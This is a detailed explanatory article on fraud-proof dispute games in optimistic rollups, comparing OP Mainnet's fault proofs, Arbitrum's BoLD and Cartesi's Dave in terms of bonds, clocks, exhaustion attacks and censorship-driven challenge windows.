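Before a contract can execute the one disputed instruction, the two sides of the dispute have to find it. On OP Mainnet, anyone can propose a state root, and anyone can join the argument about it, on either side and at any point. Optimism calls this argument a dispute game, and every proposed root starts a new one.

Anyone who thinks the root is wrong can reply with a claim about an earlier state. Like the root, this claim needs a bond, and others can reply to it in the same way. The claims form a tree, with the root at level 0 and each reply one level below the claim it answers. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* lists 73 as the deepest level.

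Claims down to level 30 are about states of the rollup. A game starts from the anchor state, a root that an earlier game confirmed, and divides each second of the rollup's time since then into 128 small transitions. Thirty halvings can search 2^30 transitions, or about 97 days of rollup time. Claims below level 30 are about states of the Cannon machine as it processes the one disputed transition. A claim at level 31 gives the machine's final state, and the remaining 42 levels can search a run of 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) instructions. This split means nobody has to run months of rollup history on a slow emulated processor.

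### A false root, move by move

Hacken's *Dispute Games & On‑Chain Resolution on OP Mainnet* explains the moves with an eight-step run and a four-level tree. The same setup also works for the adding machine, whose correct state after eight steps is (8, 36). A thief makes a mistake at step 6 and posts (8, 37) as the root. Carol, an honest challenger, replies.

| Level | Player | Move | State claimed | Result |
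|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thief | Posts the root | After step 8: (8, 37) | Falls |
| 1 | Carol | Attacks | After step 4: (4, 10) | Stands |
| 2 | Thief | Defends | After step 6: (6, 22) | Falls |
| 3 | Carol | Attacks | After step 5: (5, 15) | Stands |

A player who disagrees with the state in a claim attacks it by giving a state from earlier in the run. A player who accepts the state but thinks the disagreement lies further on gives a later state, which Optimism calls a defence. The name is confusing, because a defence also counts against the claim it answers. For example, Carol posted (4, 10) as an objection to the root. When the thief defends (4, 10), he accepts that it is correct but denies that it refutes him.

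After Carol's second attack, only step 6 is in dispute. To defeat her claim, the thief would have to show that step 6 turns (5, 15) into (6, 22). The contract would compute (6, 21), so his transaction would fail and her claim would stand.

The contract then works upwards from the deepest claims. A claim falls if any reply to it stands, and otherwise it stands. Carol's (5, 15) stands, so the thief's (6, 22) falls. That was the only reply to her (4, 10), so (4, 10) stands and the root falls. The contract does this only when someone sends it transactions, a job that Base's guide to honest play gives to the honest challenger.

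In the full game, claims at even levels support the root and claims at odd levels oppose it. Level 73 is odd, so the last claim always belongs to the challengers. If that claim is false, a supporter of the root can defeat it by having the contract execute the instruction.

### Two clocks

Each side has 3.5 days of thinking time, and its clock runs only while it is that side's turn to respond. A new claim continues the clock of the claim two levels above it, which the same side made. If nobody attacks a root, the challengers' clock runs out after 3.5 days and the root stands.

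When a player moves with less than three hours left, the contract tops up their clock to three hours for the next move. It allows six hours when the next move begins the machine stage, because the player has to run the program first, and 27 hours for executing the final instruction, because a large pre-image spends a day in the oracle's own challenge period.

If the thief only wants to waste time, he can wait almost 84 hours before his first reply and almost three hours before each of the next 35, then let the final 27 hours run out. This takes 216 hours, or nine days, plus the time Carol takes, and costs him about 330 ether in bonds.

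If one person plays slowly on both sides, the extensions can add up to 10 days and 3 hours, according to L2BEAT. Including the two original clocks, the game would last just over 17 days. Other users can still withdraw through a later root, because each root has its own game. Someone who has already proved a withdrawal against the delayed root can prove it again against another, though Base's documentation says this restarts the waiting period. On OP Mainnet, that period is seven days.

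### What the bonds pay for

The bond at level d is 0.08 × 1.09493^d ether, so each level costs about 9.5% more than the one above.

| Level | Bond (ether) | Total from the root down (ether) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.22 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 7.45 | 85.1 |
| 73 | 60 | 691.2 |

The total is the sum of a geometric series, 0.08 × (1.09493^74 − 1) / 0.09493, or about 691 ether. The challengers post 361 of this and the root's supporters post 330. Nearly all of it is posted in the machine stage, with about 210 ether in the last four levels.

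Optimism's *Bond Incentives* starts the bond schedule at 400,000 gas, roughly twice the cost of a reply at the top of the game, and ends it at 300 million gas, roughly twice the cost of submitting the largest possible pre-image. Five full Ethereum blocks can hold 300 million gas. The formula assumes a fixed price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, so 400,000 gas comes to 0.08 ether. If the actual price is 2 gwei, the bond is a hundred times the cost of the gas it represents.

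Only the deepest moves can require such large submissions, so bonds that followed the real costs would be small until the last level and then jump. Taiwo (2024) explains in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack’s Fault Proof System* that an attacker could then post cheap false claims just before the jump and force honest players to answer with much larger bonds. Raising the bond gradually with depth removes most of that advantage. Taiwo concedes that the design doesn't use capital very efficiently.

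Whoever made a claim that stands gets the bond back. When a claim falls, its bond goes to the player whose reply to it stands, or, if several replies stand, to the player whose reply is about the earliest state. At the deepest level, a fallen claim's bond goes to whoever had the contract execute the instruction. Preferring the earliest state is necessary because a false defence can sometimes be made at a position where nobody can refute it. Such a defence is always about a later state than the honest reply at the same level, so the player who made it can't take the honest player's reward.

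If Carol and the thief play to the game's maximum depth, she gets back her own 361 ether and wins his 330. He would do better to give up after her first reply, when he has lost only 0.08 ether.

### Losing on purpose and freeloading

A claim commits its author to a single state, not to the computation that produced it. L2BEAT notes that someone can therefore post a correct root and then give false midpoints. Suppose the thief posts the correct root (8, 36), attacks it under another name with the false state (4, 11), and then loses to himself by replying under his first name with another false state. In a protocol for two servers, the correct root would be rejected along with its proposer. Coutinho (2024) sums up this weakness in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* by saying that Canetti and colleagues' protocol reveals liars rather than lies.

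On OP Mainnet, an honest proposer named Alice can add the correct reply, (2, 3), next to the thief's false one. One uncountered reply is enough to defeat (4, 11), so the root survives. But Alice has to watch every branch of the tree, including those where someone already seems to be defending her position.

Optimism's specification also describes freeloader claims, which leave the result unchanged but take the reward from the honest player. Suppose Alice has posted (8, 36) and Bob attacks it with (4, 10). Bob's state is correct but doesn't refute her root, so Alice defends with (6, 21) and expects to win his bond. Bob then attacks his own claim under another name with a state from after step 2. If nobody refutes this claim, both replies stand, and Bob's comes earlier in the run, so he gets his own bond back and Alice gets nothing.

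So she must also refute the freeloader claim. This puts her on the challengers' side in that branch, where she takes over a clock that Bob may have almost used up. The three-hour top-up exists mainly for this situation.

Bob can do something similar with a false root by posting it and immediately making the correct attack on it from a second address. Carol can't make the same attack, because the contract rejects duplicate claims, so Bob gets the root's bond back when the root is rejected. He could even play all 74 levels against himself and get all 691 ether back. Assuming interest of 3% a year, locking up that much for three weeks would cost him about 1.2 ether, plus fees.

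Truebit destroys half of a loser's deposit to discourage people from playing against themselves. Optimism gives the winner the loser's whole bond, which is better for an honest challenger but makes the bond a weaker punishment. Even so, if Bob plays against himself, that doesn't get his false root accepted, because Carol can step in wherever he stops making the correct replies.

### Outspending the honest side

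Honest players can also run out of money. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) uses the term "exhaustion attacks" for attempts to outlast the defenders economically. *Base Fault Proofs no MIPS Security Review* (Xmxanuel, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a review for Spearbit, describes one against Optimism's game, in which a challenger with more money than an honest proposer can defeat a correct root.

Suppose Alice has posted a correct root and has 1,000 ether left. The attacker posts thousands of different false claims at level 1, for 0.0876 ether each. If even one goes unanswered, the root is rejected, so Alice has to answer them all at level 2, for 0.0959 ether each. She can afford 10,426 replies. The attacker makes 10,427 attacks, which cost him 913 ether, and the last one is still unanswered when her clock runs out.

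At about 200,000 gas each, the attacks would fill only 35 blocks, or seven minutes of Ethereum's capacity. The attacker can make up the states, so he doesn't need to compute anything.

He has now defeated the root, but Alice's replies still stand and would earn her nearly all of his 913 ether. For another 1,095 ether, he can attack each of them at level 3. She can't answer, so he gets all his ether back and takes her 1,000 ether too.

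Xmxanuel and colleagues recommend that a defender with limited funds accept a new dispute only if she can afford to play it and all her existing disputes to the deepest level. This rule would protect Alice's money but not her root. Each dispute could require 330 ether from her, so she could accept only three, and a fourth attack would go unanswered. The attacker would then need 0.35 ether.

Rejecting a correct root only delays withdrawals, but the thief can use the same method to get a false root accepted and then empty the rollup. Carol has only one correct attack to make on his root, and he can post false replies to it until she can't afford to answer them all. Each answer again costs her 9.5% more than his claim cost him.

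Xmxanuel and colleagues rate the problem as medium risk, arguing that anyone can join the honest side and that winning the attacker's bonds is free money. Their argument is a good answer to the 0.35-ether attack, since a stranger with a little ether could profit by answering the fourth claim. It is less convincing against an attacker with 100,000 ether, because honest strangers would have to raise slightly more than that within a few days, and somebody would have to keep replying on their behalf.

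Coutinho, who works on a rival system at Cartesi, compares the result to a vote decided by wealth and doubts that Optimism could fix it by adjusting the bonds. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, also from Cartesi, estimates that defending Optimism's game against an attack costing a million ether would take about a million ether, compared with 7 ether for Cartesi's own design. Optimism's bond schedule supports the comparison, though it comes from a competitor. One honest server is enough only if the people willing to back it have about as much money as the attacker.

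### Delays, the guardian and the September 2026 upgrade

OP Mainnet's main protection against a wrong result is a delay in which people can overrule it. After a game ends, another 3.5 days must pass before anyone can withdraw money based on its result. During this time the guardian can cancel the game, pause withdrawals or stop accepting games of that type. L2BEAT says Optimism's security council holds this role and needs signatures from ten of its thirteen members to act. A pause expires after three months unless the council extends it.

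If the guardian cancels a game, users have to re-prove their withdrawals against another root, and the contract returns every bond to whoever posted it. Alice would recover her 1,000 ether, but the attacker would also get his bonds back, so a failed attempt to rob the rollup might cost him little more than fees.

Even after an ordinary game, Carol must wait 3.5 days from when the result is final to collect her winnings. During this delay, the owner of the contract that holds the bonds can recover them if a bug has awarded them to the wrong people. These measures don't give the honest side more money during a dispute, so against a rich enough attacker, users' safety depends on the council noticing the false result and acting in time.

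On 24 September 2026 Optimism moved OP Mainnet to a new version of the game, changing the accepted type from 8 to 9. Optimism's *Upgrade 20* explains that the new type identifies states by timestamp instead of block number and uses a format with room for several chains. One game could eventually cover several chains at the same moment, but for now each game covers only one. Games already in progress continued under the old rules. Cantina's *Optimism*, a security review of the upgrade, lists six low-risk and eight informational findings. One finding is that the contracts don't check that a new chain's starting root is correct when the chain is set up.

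The upgrade also removed a special challenge for roots with the wrong block number. Whoever succeeded with this challenge won the root's bond, even if someone else had already refuted the root. Xmxanuel and colleagues had pointed out that a thief could post a root with a wrong number, wait for an honest challenger to refute it, and then use the special challenge to recover his own bond. In the new game, a wrong timestamp makes the root false like any other error, and challengers refute it with ordinary moves.

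The bonds, clocks and depths stayed the same, so the exhaustion attack still works. The upgrade also changed the fallback that the guardian can switch to in an emergency. In the old fallback, one approved proposer and one approved challenger could still play a dispute. Optimism's *Upgrading a Chain From Output Roots to Super Roots* describes the new one as having no bonds, and L2BEAT notes that it has no challenger or machine either. If the approved proposer posts a false root in this mode, the guardian has to cancel it before it becomes final.

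## Arbitrum's BoLD and the defence against delay

On OP Mainnet, users can withdraw through another root while one root is in dispute. On Arbitrum, each claim builds on the one before, and according to Arbitrum, a dispute delays every pending withdrawal. An attacker who cannot get a false claim accepted can therefore still delay withdrawals by prolonging a dispute, and Arbitrum's first dispute system made this fairly cheap.

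### The first design and the delay attack

Kalodner and colleagues designed Arbitrum's disputes for two parties, one defending a claim and the other challenging it. Alvarez and colleagues describe the version that Arbitrum launched in 2020, in which Daria, the defender, and Charlie, the challenger, settle their disagreement by bisection. Each has a clock of about a week, so a match can take two weeks if both stall.

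An honest party always wins its own match. But Daria could also back the correct result and then lose on purpose, like the thief on OP Mainnet, so her loss had to count only against her, not against the claim. Honest parties therefore couldn't rely on anyone else to defend the correct claim, and each had to post its own bond. The dispute ended only when everyone still in it backed the same claim.

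Each party could play only one match at a time. Suppose an attacker has ten identities and uses one to back a false claim and the other nine to back the correct one. The false claimant plays the other nine in turn, each losing as slowly as possible, before it faces an honest party and loses. The ten matches take about 20 weeks and cost the attacker ten bonds. With 100 identities, the delay is almost four years. More honest parties wouldn't shorten it if the attacker can control the order of transactions and so choose his opponents, as Alvarez and colleagues assume.

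Arbitrum could have let everyone play everyone else at once, but ten honest parties facing ten attackers would then have had to play 100 matches. It instead limited participation to a list of just over ten organisations with reputations to protect. Cartesi's first protocol had the same weakness, as Coutinho acknowledges. Arbitrum's list remained closed until 12 February 2025, when it introduced its current system, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), on Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova.

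### Committing to the whole history

In BoLD, a claim commits its author to every intermediate state as well as the final one. Nehab and Teixeira had already published this idea in 2022, and Arbitrum's team developed it independently.

Suppose the adding machine runs for four steps. Alice, who is honest, hashes the states (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and (4, 10) and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. A thief does the same with (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 7) and (4, 11). They post the roots of their trees, which differ. To bisect her claim, Alice must give one hash for each half of her history, and the contract checks that the two combine to give her root. The thief does the same. Only the second halves differ, so the dispute moves to steps 3 and 4. After one more bisection, they disagree about whether step 3 ends at (3, 6) or (3, 7), and the contract executes that step.

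Neither of them can change their claims partway through. If the thief posted Alice's root under another name, he couldn't lose on purpose by claiming (2, 4) as the second state, because he would need a hash collision to connect (2, 4) to that root. Every valid move defending a correct root is therefore correct, whoever makes it.

This is why a bond in BoLD backs a claim, not a person. If Alice goes offline in the middle of a dispute, Carol can continue from Alice's last move without knowing or trusting her. The honest side needs only one bond behind the correct claim, however many people defend it.

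### Edges and timers

Arbitrum calls each claimed stretch of history an edge. Alice's and the thief's edges for steps 1 to 4 are rivals because they cover the same steps but contain different histories. A party can bisect an edge into two new edges only if the edge has a rival. In the example, Alice and the thief share one edge for steps 1 and 2, which has no rival.

Every edge has a timer that runs until a rival appears. An edge's total is the time on its own timer plus the smaller of its two halves' totals. Once the total for a whole claim reaches 6.4 days, the length of the challenge window, the contract can accept the claim.

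When Alice bisects her edge, the new edge for steps 3 and 4 has no rival yet, so its timer starts. The thief can stop it by bisecting his own edge. Alice then bisects again, and a new timer starts. If the thief stops replying, her time keeps accumulating until she wins. If he continues to the last step, he has no move left after her one-step proof.

Let T be the length of the window, C the total time the thief can keep Alice's transactions off Ethereum, and D the few hours she needs to make her moves. Her side loses time only while she is preparing a move or waiting for Ethereum to include one, so it can lose at most C + D. Her side therefore accumulates T within T + C + D. The thief's side gains time only while hers is losing it, so it can never have more than C + D. If C + D is less than T, Alice wins within 2T.

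With a window of 6.4 days, that is 12.8 days. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* adds a two-day grace period, in which the security council can step in, and a little time for computation. The maximum is about 14.8 days, however many identities the attacker has. If the attacker can't block transactions, a dispute adds only a few hours and the grace period to the normal wait, since the correct claim also gets credit for the time before a rival appeared.

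### Three levels, three bonds

Committing to the state after every instruction would take far too much work. A single Arbitrum block can require up to 2^42 instructions, and a list of that many hashes would take up about 140 terabytes. Arbitrum therefore divides disputes into three levels. At the top level, the parties commit to the state after each of up to 2^26 blocks. Once they have found the disputed block, they divide it into up to 2^19 pieces of 2^23 instructions each. At the lowest level, they divide the disputed piece into single instructions. With this division, the longest list of hashes takes up about 2 gigabytes.

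The top-level claim doesn't commit its backers to a particular history of what happened inside a block, so someone who backed the correct claim can still post one or more false histories at the next level down. BoLD therefore requires a new bond for each new history at the lower levels.

| What the bond backs | Bond (ether) |
|---|---|
| A claim about the rollup's state | 3,600 |
| A history of one block, in large pieces | 555 |
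| A history of one piece, instruction by instruction | 79 |

Bisections within a level need no bond, but each false claim at one level can force the honest side to post a bond at the next level down. An attacker's 3,600 ether can tie up 555 ether of the defenders' money, a ratio of about 6.5, and 555 ether at the middle level can tie up 79, a ratio of about 7. Arbitrum calculates that when transaction fees from a period of very high prices are included, the attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. On OP Mainnet, by contrast, each reply costs slightly more than the claim it answers.

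BoLD's ratio is a big improvement, but an attacker with 100,000 ether could still outlast defenders who together could raise less than about 15,500. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* warns that such an attack could end in the theft of users' funds. A higher ratio would make the top bond much larger, because the bonds have to grow by the same factor at every level. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a top bond of a million ether.

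The top bond also has to make delay expensive for an attacker. Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion of users' assets in October 2024. If users could have earned 5% a year on those assets elsewhere, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. The 3,600-ether bond was worth about $9.2 million at the ether price Arbitrum used.

### Who can afford to take part

Anyone can watch the chain for the cost of running a node. But defending it alone at all three levels would require at least 4,234 ether, or about $12.7 million at $3,000 per ether, and more if there are several false claims.

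People with less money can pool it in a contract that collects contributions of any size towards the bond for a particular claim. Anybody can create such a contract, and contributors can check the claim with their own nodes. They don't have to trust whoever created the pool, because nobody can misrepresent a correct claim once the pool has posted it. Nehab and colleagues still object that the bonds exclude independent players. Their objection has some force, since a group of strangers might have to notice a false claim, check it and raise 3,600 ether in less than a week. If the usual proposer has already posted the correct claim, the group only needs to raise the bonds for the lower levels.

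Arbitrum plans to give defenders 1% of the money that attackers lose and to refund their transaction fees. A single false claim would forfeit 3,600 ether, so the reward would be 36 ether. Someone who had posted the only 555-ether bond against it would earn about 6.5% in a couple of weeks. Defenders have to prove their identity, and Arbitrum's token holders have to vote to pay them. The rest of the forfeited money goes to the token holders' treasury.

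The payments can't be fully automatic either. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the contract may correctly accept a top-level claim partly because of a false lower-level history that nobody had time to refute. The record of moves doesn't show which lower-level histories were correct, so someone has to recompute them to find out who deserves a reward.

Arbitrum also proposed paying proposers an annual fee for locking up their bond. At the suggested rate of 3% to 4%, this comes to 108 to 144 ether a year. The Arbitrum Foundation planned to run a proposer without taking the fee.

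In October 2026, L2BEAT listed the same challenge window and maximum dispute time for Arbitrum One as for Nova, plus the two-day grace period. Proposers could post new claims every 15 minutes, although Arbitrum's documentation still gave a minimum interval of one hour. The security council could replace the contracts immediately with nine of its twelve signatures.

### Refereed tournaments and Dave

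Nehab and Teixeira use the same kind of commitment to run a knockout tournament, in which the contract pairs off the competing claims in each round. The correct claim plays one match per round, so it must win four matches if there are 15 false claims and 20 if there are a million. The honest side's work thus grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents, while in BoLD it grows in proportion to that number.

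The tournament is slow, though. When a deadline is missed, the contract can't distinguish whether the party gave up or had its transactions blocked, so every round has to allow for about a week of blocking, even if the attacker has already used up his ability to block. Against 15 false claims, the tournament takes four weeks, or five if the attacker blocks transactions for a week. Against a million, it takes about five months.

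Dividing the computation into levels makes this much worse, because a match at one level can contain a whole tournament at the next level down. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that an attacker could cause a delay of 4 × 4 = 16 weeks with two levels and eight false claims in each tournament, or 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks with three levels and only four false claims in each. They estimate that either attack would require fewer than 80 bonds.

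Dave, the newer design by Nehab and colleagues, gives each claim many chances. The contract puts the claims into groups of four, and in each 18-hour round every claim plays the other three in its group simultaneously. A claim that doesn't win all three matches receives a demotion, and the contract eliminates any claim with 21 demotions. To make the correct claim lose a match, an attacker has to block its defenders' transactions for at least eight hours. Eliminating it would therefore take a full week of blocking, so an attacker who can block transactions for less than a week in total can't do it. The protocol needs to allow only one week for such delays over the entire dispute.

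The contract groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. Otherwise, an attacker could let half of his claims lose every match to the other half. After 21 rounds he would still have the winning half, with no demotions, and could repeat the process.

The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to K + log_G N + √(K log_G N), where K is the number of demotions allowed, G is the group size and N is the number of claims. Nehab and colleagues also searched by computer for the attacker's best strategy, which delayed the result by about 22 days with 16 claims, 33 days with 65,536 and 43 days with 4.3 billion. They suggest a variant with 10-hour rounds that would cut these delays by almost half, but they haven't proved a bound for it.

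Dave also avoids levels, by making each step in its history cover many instructions so that the list of states is short enough to hash. When a match reaches a single step, a defender produces a validity proof for that step alone, and the contract checks the proof instead of executing the instructions. Proving one step takes far less computing power than proving the whole run, but Dave's safety also depends on the proof system.

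The table below compares the systems when an attacker posts 15 false claims. It assumes a one-week challenge window, omits Arbitrum's grace period and uses Nehab and colleagues' estimate of 0.05 ether per match for the tournaments. The knockout tournament has a single level, which in practice would require validity proofs like Dave's.

| System | Delay without blocking | Delay with a week of blocking | Defenders' capital (ether) | Defenders' computation | Attacker's bonds (ether) |
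|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD | 7 days | 14 days | 11,925 plus fees | Up to 15 disputes at once | 54,000 |
| Knockout tournament | 28 days | 35 days | About 1.2 | 4 matches, one at a time | 15 |
| Dave | 22 days | 37 days | 7 to 10 | Up to 3 matches at once, for 29 to 49 rounds | 45 |
| Dave with 10-hour rounds | 12 days | 20 days | 7 to 10 | Up to 3 matches at once, for 29 to 49 rounds | 45 |

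The attacks in the table cost very different amounts. Nehab and colleagues instead compare the protocols when each faces an attacker who spends 3 million ether. BoLD's defenders would need about 465,000 ether but could finish in a week. Dave's defenders would need 10 ether and five weeks, and defenders in a knockout tournament would need 2 ether and 22 weeks.

### The dispute over cheap bonds

In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup, who helped design BoLD, considers it unfair to compare its three-level version with a system that uses validity proofs. The paper calculates what a single-level version that also uses validity proofs would cost. Defeating each false claim would take about 1.3 ether in fees. If the bond is B ether, an attacker with T ether can post T/B false claims, so the defenders need 1.3 × T/B + B ether. This is smallest when B = √(1.3 × T). For an attacker with 3 million ether,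 the best bond is about 2,000 ether, and the defenders need about 4,000 in total. Their cost grows with the square root of the attacker's budget, much more slowly than under the current system but faster than in Dave, where it grows logarithmically.

Shoup also argues that Dave's 3-ether bond makes delay too cheap. Even with 10-hour rounds, one false claim would hold up withdrawals for an extra 42 hours. If users were withdrawing all of the million ether then on Arbitrum, and could otherwise earn 5% a year on it, the delay would cost them about 240 ether. Replying to a reader who asked about more typical conditions, Shoup calculated from a week of real withdrawals that the cost would be only 1.4 ether. But Arbitrum occasionally has single withdrawals of 100,000 ether, and the same delay would cost the owner about 24 ether.

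A 3-ether bond therefore seems adequate on an ordinary day but too low to protect a large withdrawal. Raising it to 30 ether would deal with that example and still leave Dave far more affordable than BoLD. A rich attacker can only slow Dave down, whereas one who outspends the defenders on Arbitrum can take everything. Delay seems the better risk, as long as it lasts weeks and not years.

Other designs are meant to avoid the choice. *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) lets the honest side use its winnings from earlier rounds to pay for later ones, so that side needs only a fixed amount of money to start. Shoup suggests that defenders who face about ten or more false claims could produce a validity proof for the entire disputed claim, which he estimates would cost at most 0.8 ether. *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) reports that several projects have adopted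 disputes that a single validity proof can settle, and that Arbitrum has signalled interest.

### What a bond can and cannot do

A bond deters attackers only if they can't win it back by playing both sides, as Bob could on OP Mainnet. If they can, griefing (spending money to impose costs or delay on others) becomes very cheap. BoLD's 1% reward prevents this, because an attacker who refutes his own 3,600-ether claim gets back at most 36 ether. The small reward is also meant to discourage honest parties from wasting fees in a race to make each move first, but it leaves honest defenders earning much less than they would on OP Mainnet.

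An attacker who can't block transactions can still buy about two extra days of delay on Arbitrum by forfeiting a bond of 3,600 ether. Two days' interest on a million ether at 5% a year is about 274 ether, so he pays roughly 13 times what the delay costs users. That would deter most people, but perhaps not a competitor or someone who had bet heavily on a fall in the price of Arbitrum's token. The treasury receives the bond, so users who had to wait get no compensation unless the token holders vote for it.

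Bonds offer much less protection against theft, because a thief who succeeds gets his bond back. Suppose he could steal a million ether with one false claim. He would profit on average if the chance that nobody stopped him were above 3,600/1,003,600, or about 0.36%. Doubling the bond would only raise this to 0.71%. Users depend instead on the near-certainty that somebody will dispute the claim and can afford to see the dispute through.

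A bond also does not stop people from colluding by staying silent. BoLD takes money from those who back false claims but not from those who see one and do nothing, so a thief could offer proposers a share of the proceeds to ignore his false claim. Under Arbitrum's closed list, he would have known whom to bribe. Now a stranger could also challenge the claim if they raised enough ether in time.

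## The seven-day challenge window and censorship

The moves in a dispute take less than a day if nobody stalls, but users of OP Mainnet and Arbitrum wait about a week to withdraw. Most of that week is extra time in case somebody censors valid transactions by keeping them off the base chain. If Ethereum's validators leave out Carol's moves, the thief's false root wins by default. The biggest misconception about the window, according to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* (2025), is that the number of moves determines its length.

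### Noticing and replying

Carol's software should notice a false root within minutes, but software and networks sometimes fail. In *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, Buterin imagines a lone challenger who sleeps for eight hours after the false claim appears and wakes up just as Ethereum splits into two competing chains. The worst split, in 2016, lasted about twelve hours, so she could still object within a day. One commenter replied that nobody should be sending challenges by hand.

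According to a reply to L2BEAT's post, an honest player in Optimism's game needs less than five minutes to compute each move, except the first claim about the Cannon machine's run, which takes up to three hours. Computing 35 moves therefore adds less than six hours.

### Weak censorship

In weak censorship, some block producers leave a transaction out of their blocks, perhaps because someone bribed them. The censorship fails as soon as one producer includes the transaction (Felten, 2023, *Reducing challenge times in rollups*). Ethereum picks a validator at random to propose a block in each twelve-second slot, and seven days contain 50,400 slots. If the censors hold 99% of the slots, the chance that they exclude a transaction from all 50,400 is 0.99^50,400, or about one in 10^220.

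A dispute takes many transactions, and Carol can't send the next one until the thief has answered her previous one. If she has 35 moves to make, she needs 35 separate slots with an honest producer. The table assumes she has a seven-day clock and spends no time computing.

| Slots held by censors | Chance that one transaction never gets in | Chance that Carol can't finish 35 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10^220 | 1 in 10^166 |
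| 99.9% | 1 in 10^22 | About 1 in 100 |

At 99.9%, a single transaction is still practically certain to get through, but a long dispute has become risky.

L2BEAT's estimate for 99% censorship is more cautious. A move has a 99.99% chance of getting into a block within about 917 slots, or three hours, so L2BEAT allows three hours for each of 35 moves, or about 4.5 days. But the moves are extremely unlikely to all take that long, and the whole dispute has a 99.99% chance of needing no more than about 20 hours of waiting.

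### Bidding for block space

These figures assume that a fixed share of producers censor. A thief who stands to gain billions could instead try to bribe whoever produces the next block. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this as a series of auctions, one per block. In each round, Carol offers the producer a tip to include her next move. The thief sees her offer and can match it to keep the move out. The winner pays their own bid, and the loser pays nothing.

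Suppose there are T rounds and Carol has to win N of them. If she has D dollars, her best simple strategy is to offer D/N in every round. To stop her, the thief must win T − N + 1 rounds, spending at least D/N on each, so he wins if his budget is at least D × (T − N + 1)/N. Otherwise, Carol wins. For example, if Carol has $100 and must win two of ten rounds, she offers $50 each time, and the thief has to win nine rounds, which costs him $450.

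The advantage is much larger over a week. Berger and colleagues use 50,000 blocks and 60 moves for a BoLD dispute, which gives Carol an advantage of about 832 to 1. She needs about $12 million against a thief willing to spend $10 billion, which is roughly what they thought he could steal from Arbitrum.

An estimated 2% of producers are harder to bribe because they use Ethereum's default software, which fills each block with the transactions that pay the highest tip per unit of gas. To keep Carol's move out of such a block, the thief has to fill it with transactions that pay more. With the 30-million gas limit of the time and moves of 500,000 gas, this cost him about 60 times her tip and reduced the money she needed to $5.6 million. If the 2% figure still holds, the current limit of 60 million gas would reduce that to about $3.7 million.

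Carol may need more than this, because the thief can increase the number of moves she has to make, as L2BEAT points out in *Cont*, a follow-up to its first post. If he doubles the number to 120 by making further false claims, she needs about $24 million. She automatically gets her bond back if she wins, but not her tips. However, the model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises exponentially when blocks stay full and would make it hard for the thief to keep filling them.

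Under the formula, halving the number of moves helps about as much as doubling the window. One reply to L2BEAT suggests putting 4,095 intermediate hashes into a blob with each move, so that neither side needs more than four moves. Carol would then need only $800,000 against the $10 billion thief.

### When a majority of validators censors

In strong censorship, a majority of validators refuses to build on any block that contains Carol's move. An honest producer can include the move, but the majority then extends the chain from an earlier block, which excludes the honest producer's block. The majority can do this every time, so waiting for an honest producer's slot no longer helps Carol.

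A majority like this can delay ordinary payments, but it can't take ether from someone's account on Ethereum, because it can't forge the owner's signature. An optimistic rollup is more vulnerable because its contract accepts any root that goes unchallenged during the challenge window. The forum post *nearly zero cost attack scenario on optimistic rollup* described how an attacker could use this to steal funds when Ethereum still relied on miners. The attacker would rent most of the mining power for less than $100,000 an hour, post a false root and block every challenge. Mining rewards would offset almost all of the attacker's costs.

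The remedy is a fork, in which Ethereum's users abandon the censored chain and agree on new software that excludes the censors and destroys the ether they have locked up as validators. L2BEAT divides the week as follows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First day | People detect the censorship |
| Days two to six | They agree on a fork, write the software and switch to it |
| Day seven | The honest side plays the dispute |

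The five days for a fork are partly a guess. Buterin notes that Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. According to another reply, the fork that reversed the theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, took nearly a month. Buterin thinks a fork against censors could be quicker, because a minority of validators can start rejecting the censors' blocks without changing Ethereum's rules. But he expects an attacker to spread confusion among the people who have to agree on it.

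They might not agree at all. One of Buterin's critics asks whether anybody would fork Ethereum to save a rollup holding $20 million, and adds that an attacker could profit by betting on a fall in ether's price, even if the fork destroyed their stake. L2BEAT itself mentions the alternative of accepting that optimistic rollups will always be less secure than rollups with validity proofs.

An attacker can also censor intermittently. If he delays each of Carol's 35 moves by five hours and lets transactions through in between, she loses 175 hours, more than the 168 hours on a seven-day clock, although no single delay is long. People therefore have to recognise this pattern within a day too. The plan also fails if the attacker still has a majority after the fork and starts censoring again.

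Neither of the two big rollups fits the plan exactly. On Arbitrum One, a fork at the end of day six would leave the honest side about nine hours, plus the two-day grace period. Challengers on OP Mainnet have only 3.5 days on their clock, so a majority that blocked them for that long would win the game with a false root. If the fork came at the end of day six, the guardian would have about a day to cancel the result.

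### Shorter windows and paused clocks

Several proposals would keep the long delay only for emergencies. L2BEAT suggests letting contracts look up when Ethereum last forked, so they could give the honest side more time after an attack. This would require a change to Ethereum.

Felten proposed a contract that tests whether strong censorship could have happened. Each block that a majority of validators discards leaves an empty slot, and the contract can count empty slots by comparing the number of blocks with the time that has passed. If at least 10% of validators are honest, the chance that they propose 34 or fewer blocks over 688 slots (about 2 hours and 18 minutes) is below one in a million. So if no more than 34 of those slots are empty, the majority almost certainly didn't discard all the honest blocks, and a challenger had a chance to object. The rollup could then accept the claim early.

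Normally about 1% of slots are empty, so the test would usually pass. After an Ethereum upgrade in 2023, about 10% were empty for a day, which would have sent the rollup back to the full week, a safe but inconvenient result. A more serious weakness is that an attacker who knows the upcoming proposers can wait for a run of his own validators. Adding 64 slots to the test helps with this, but according to L2BEAT, the idea was dropped in 2024 because of other possible attacks.

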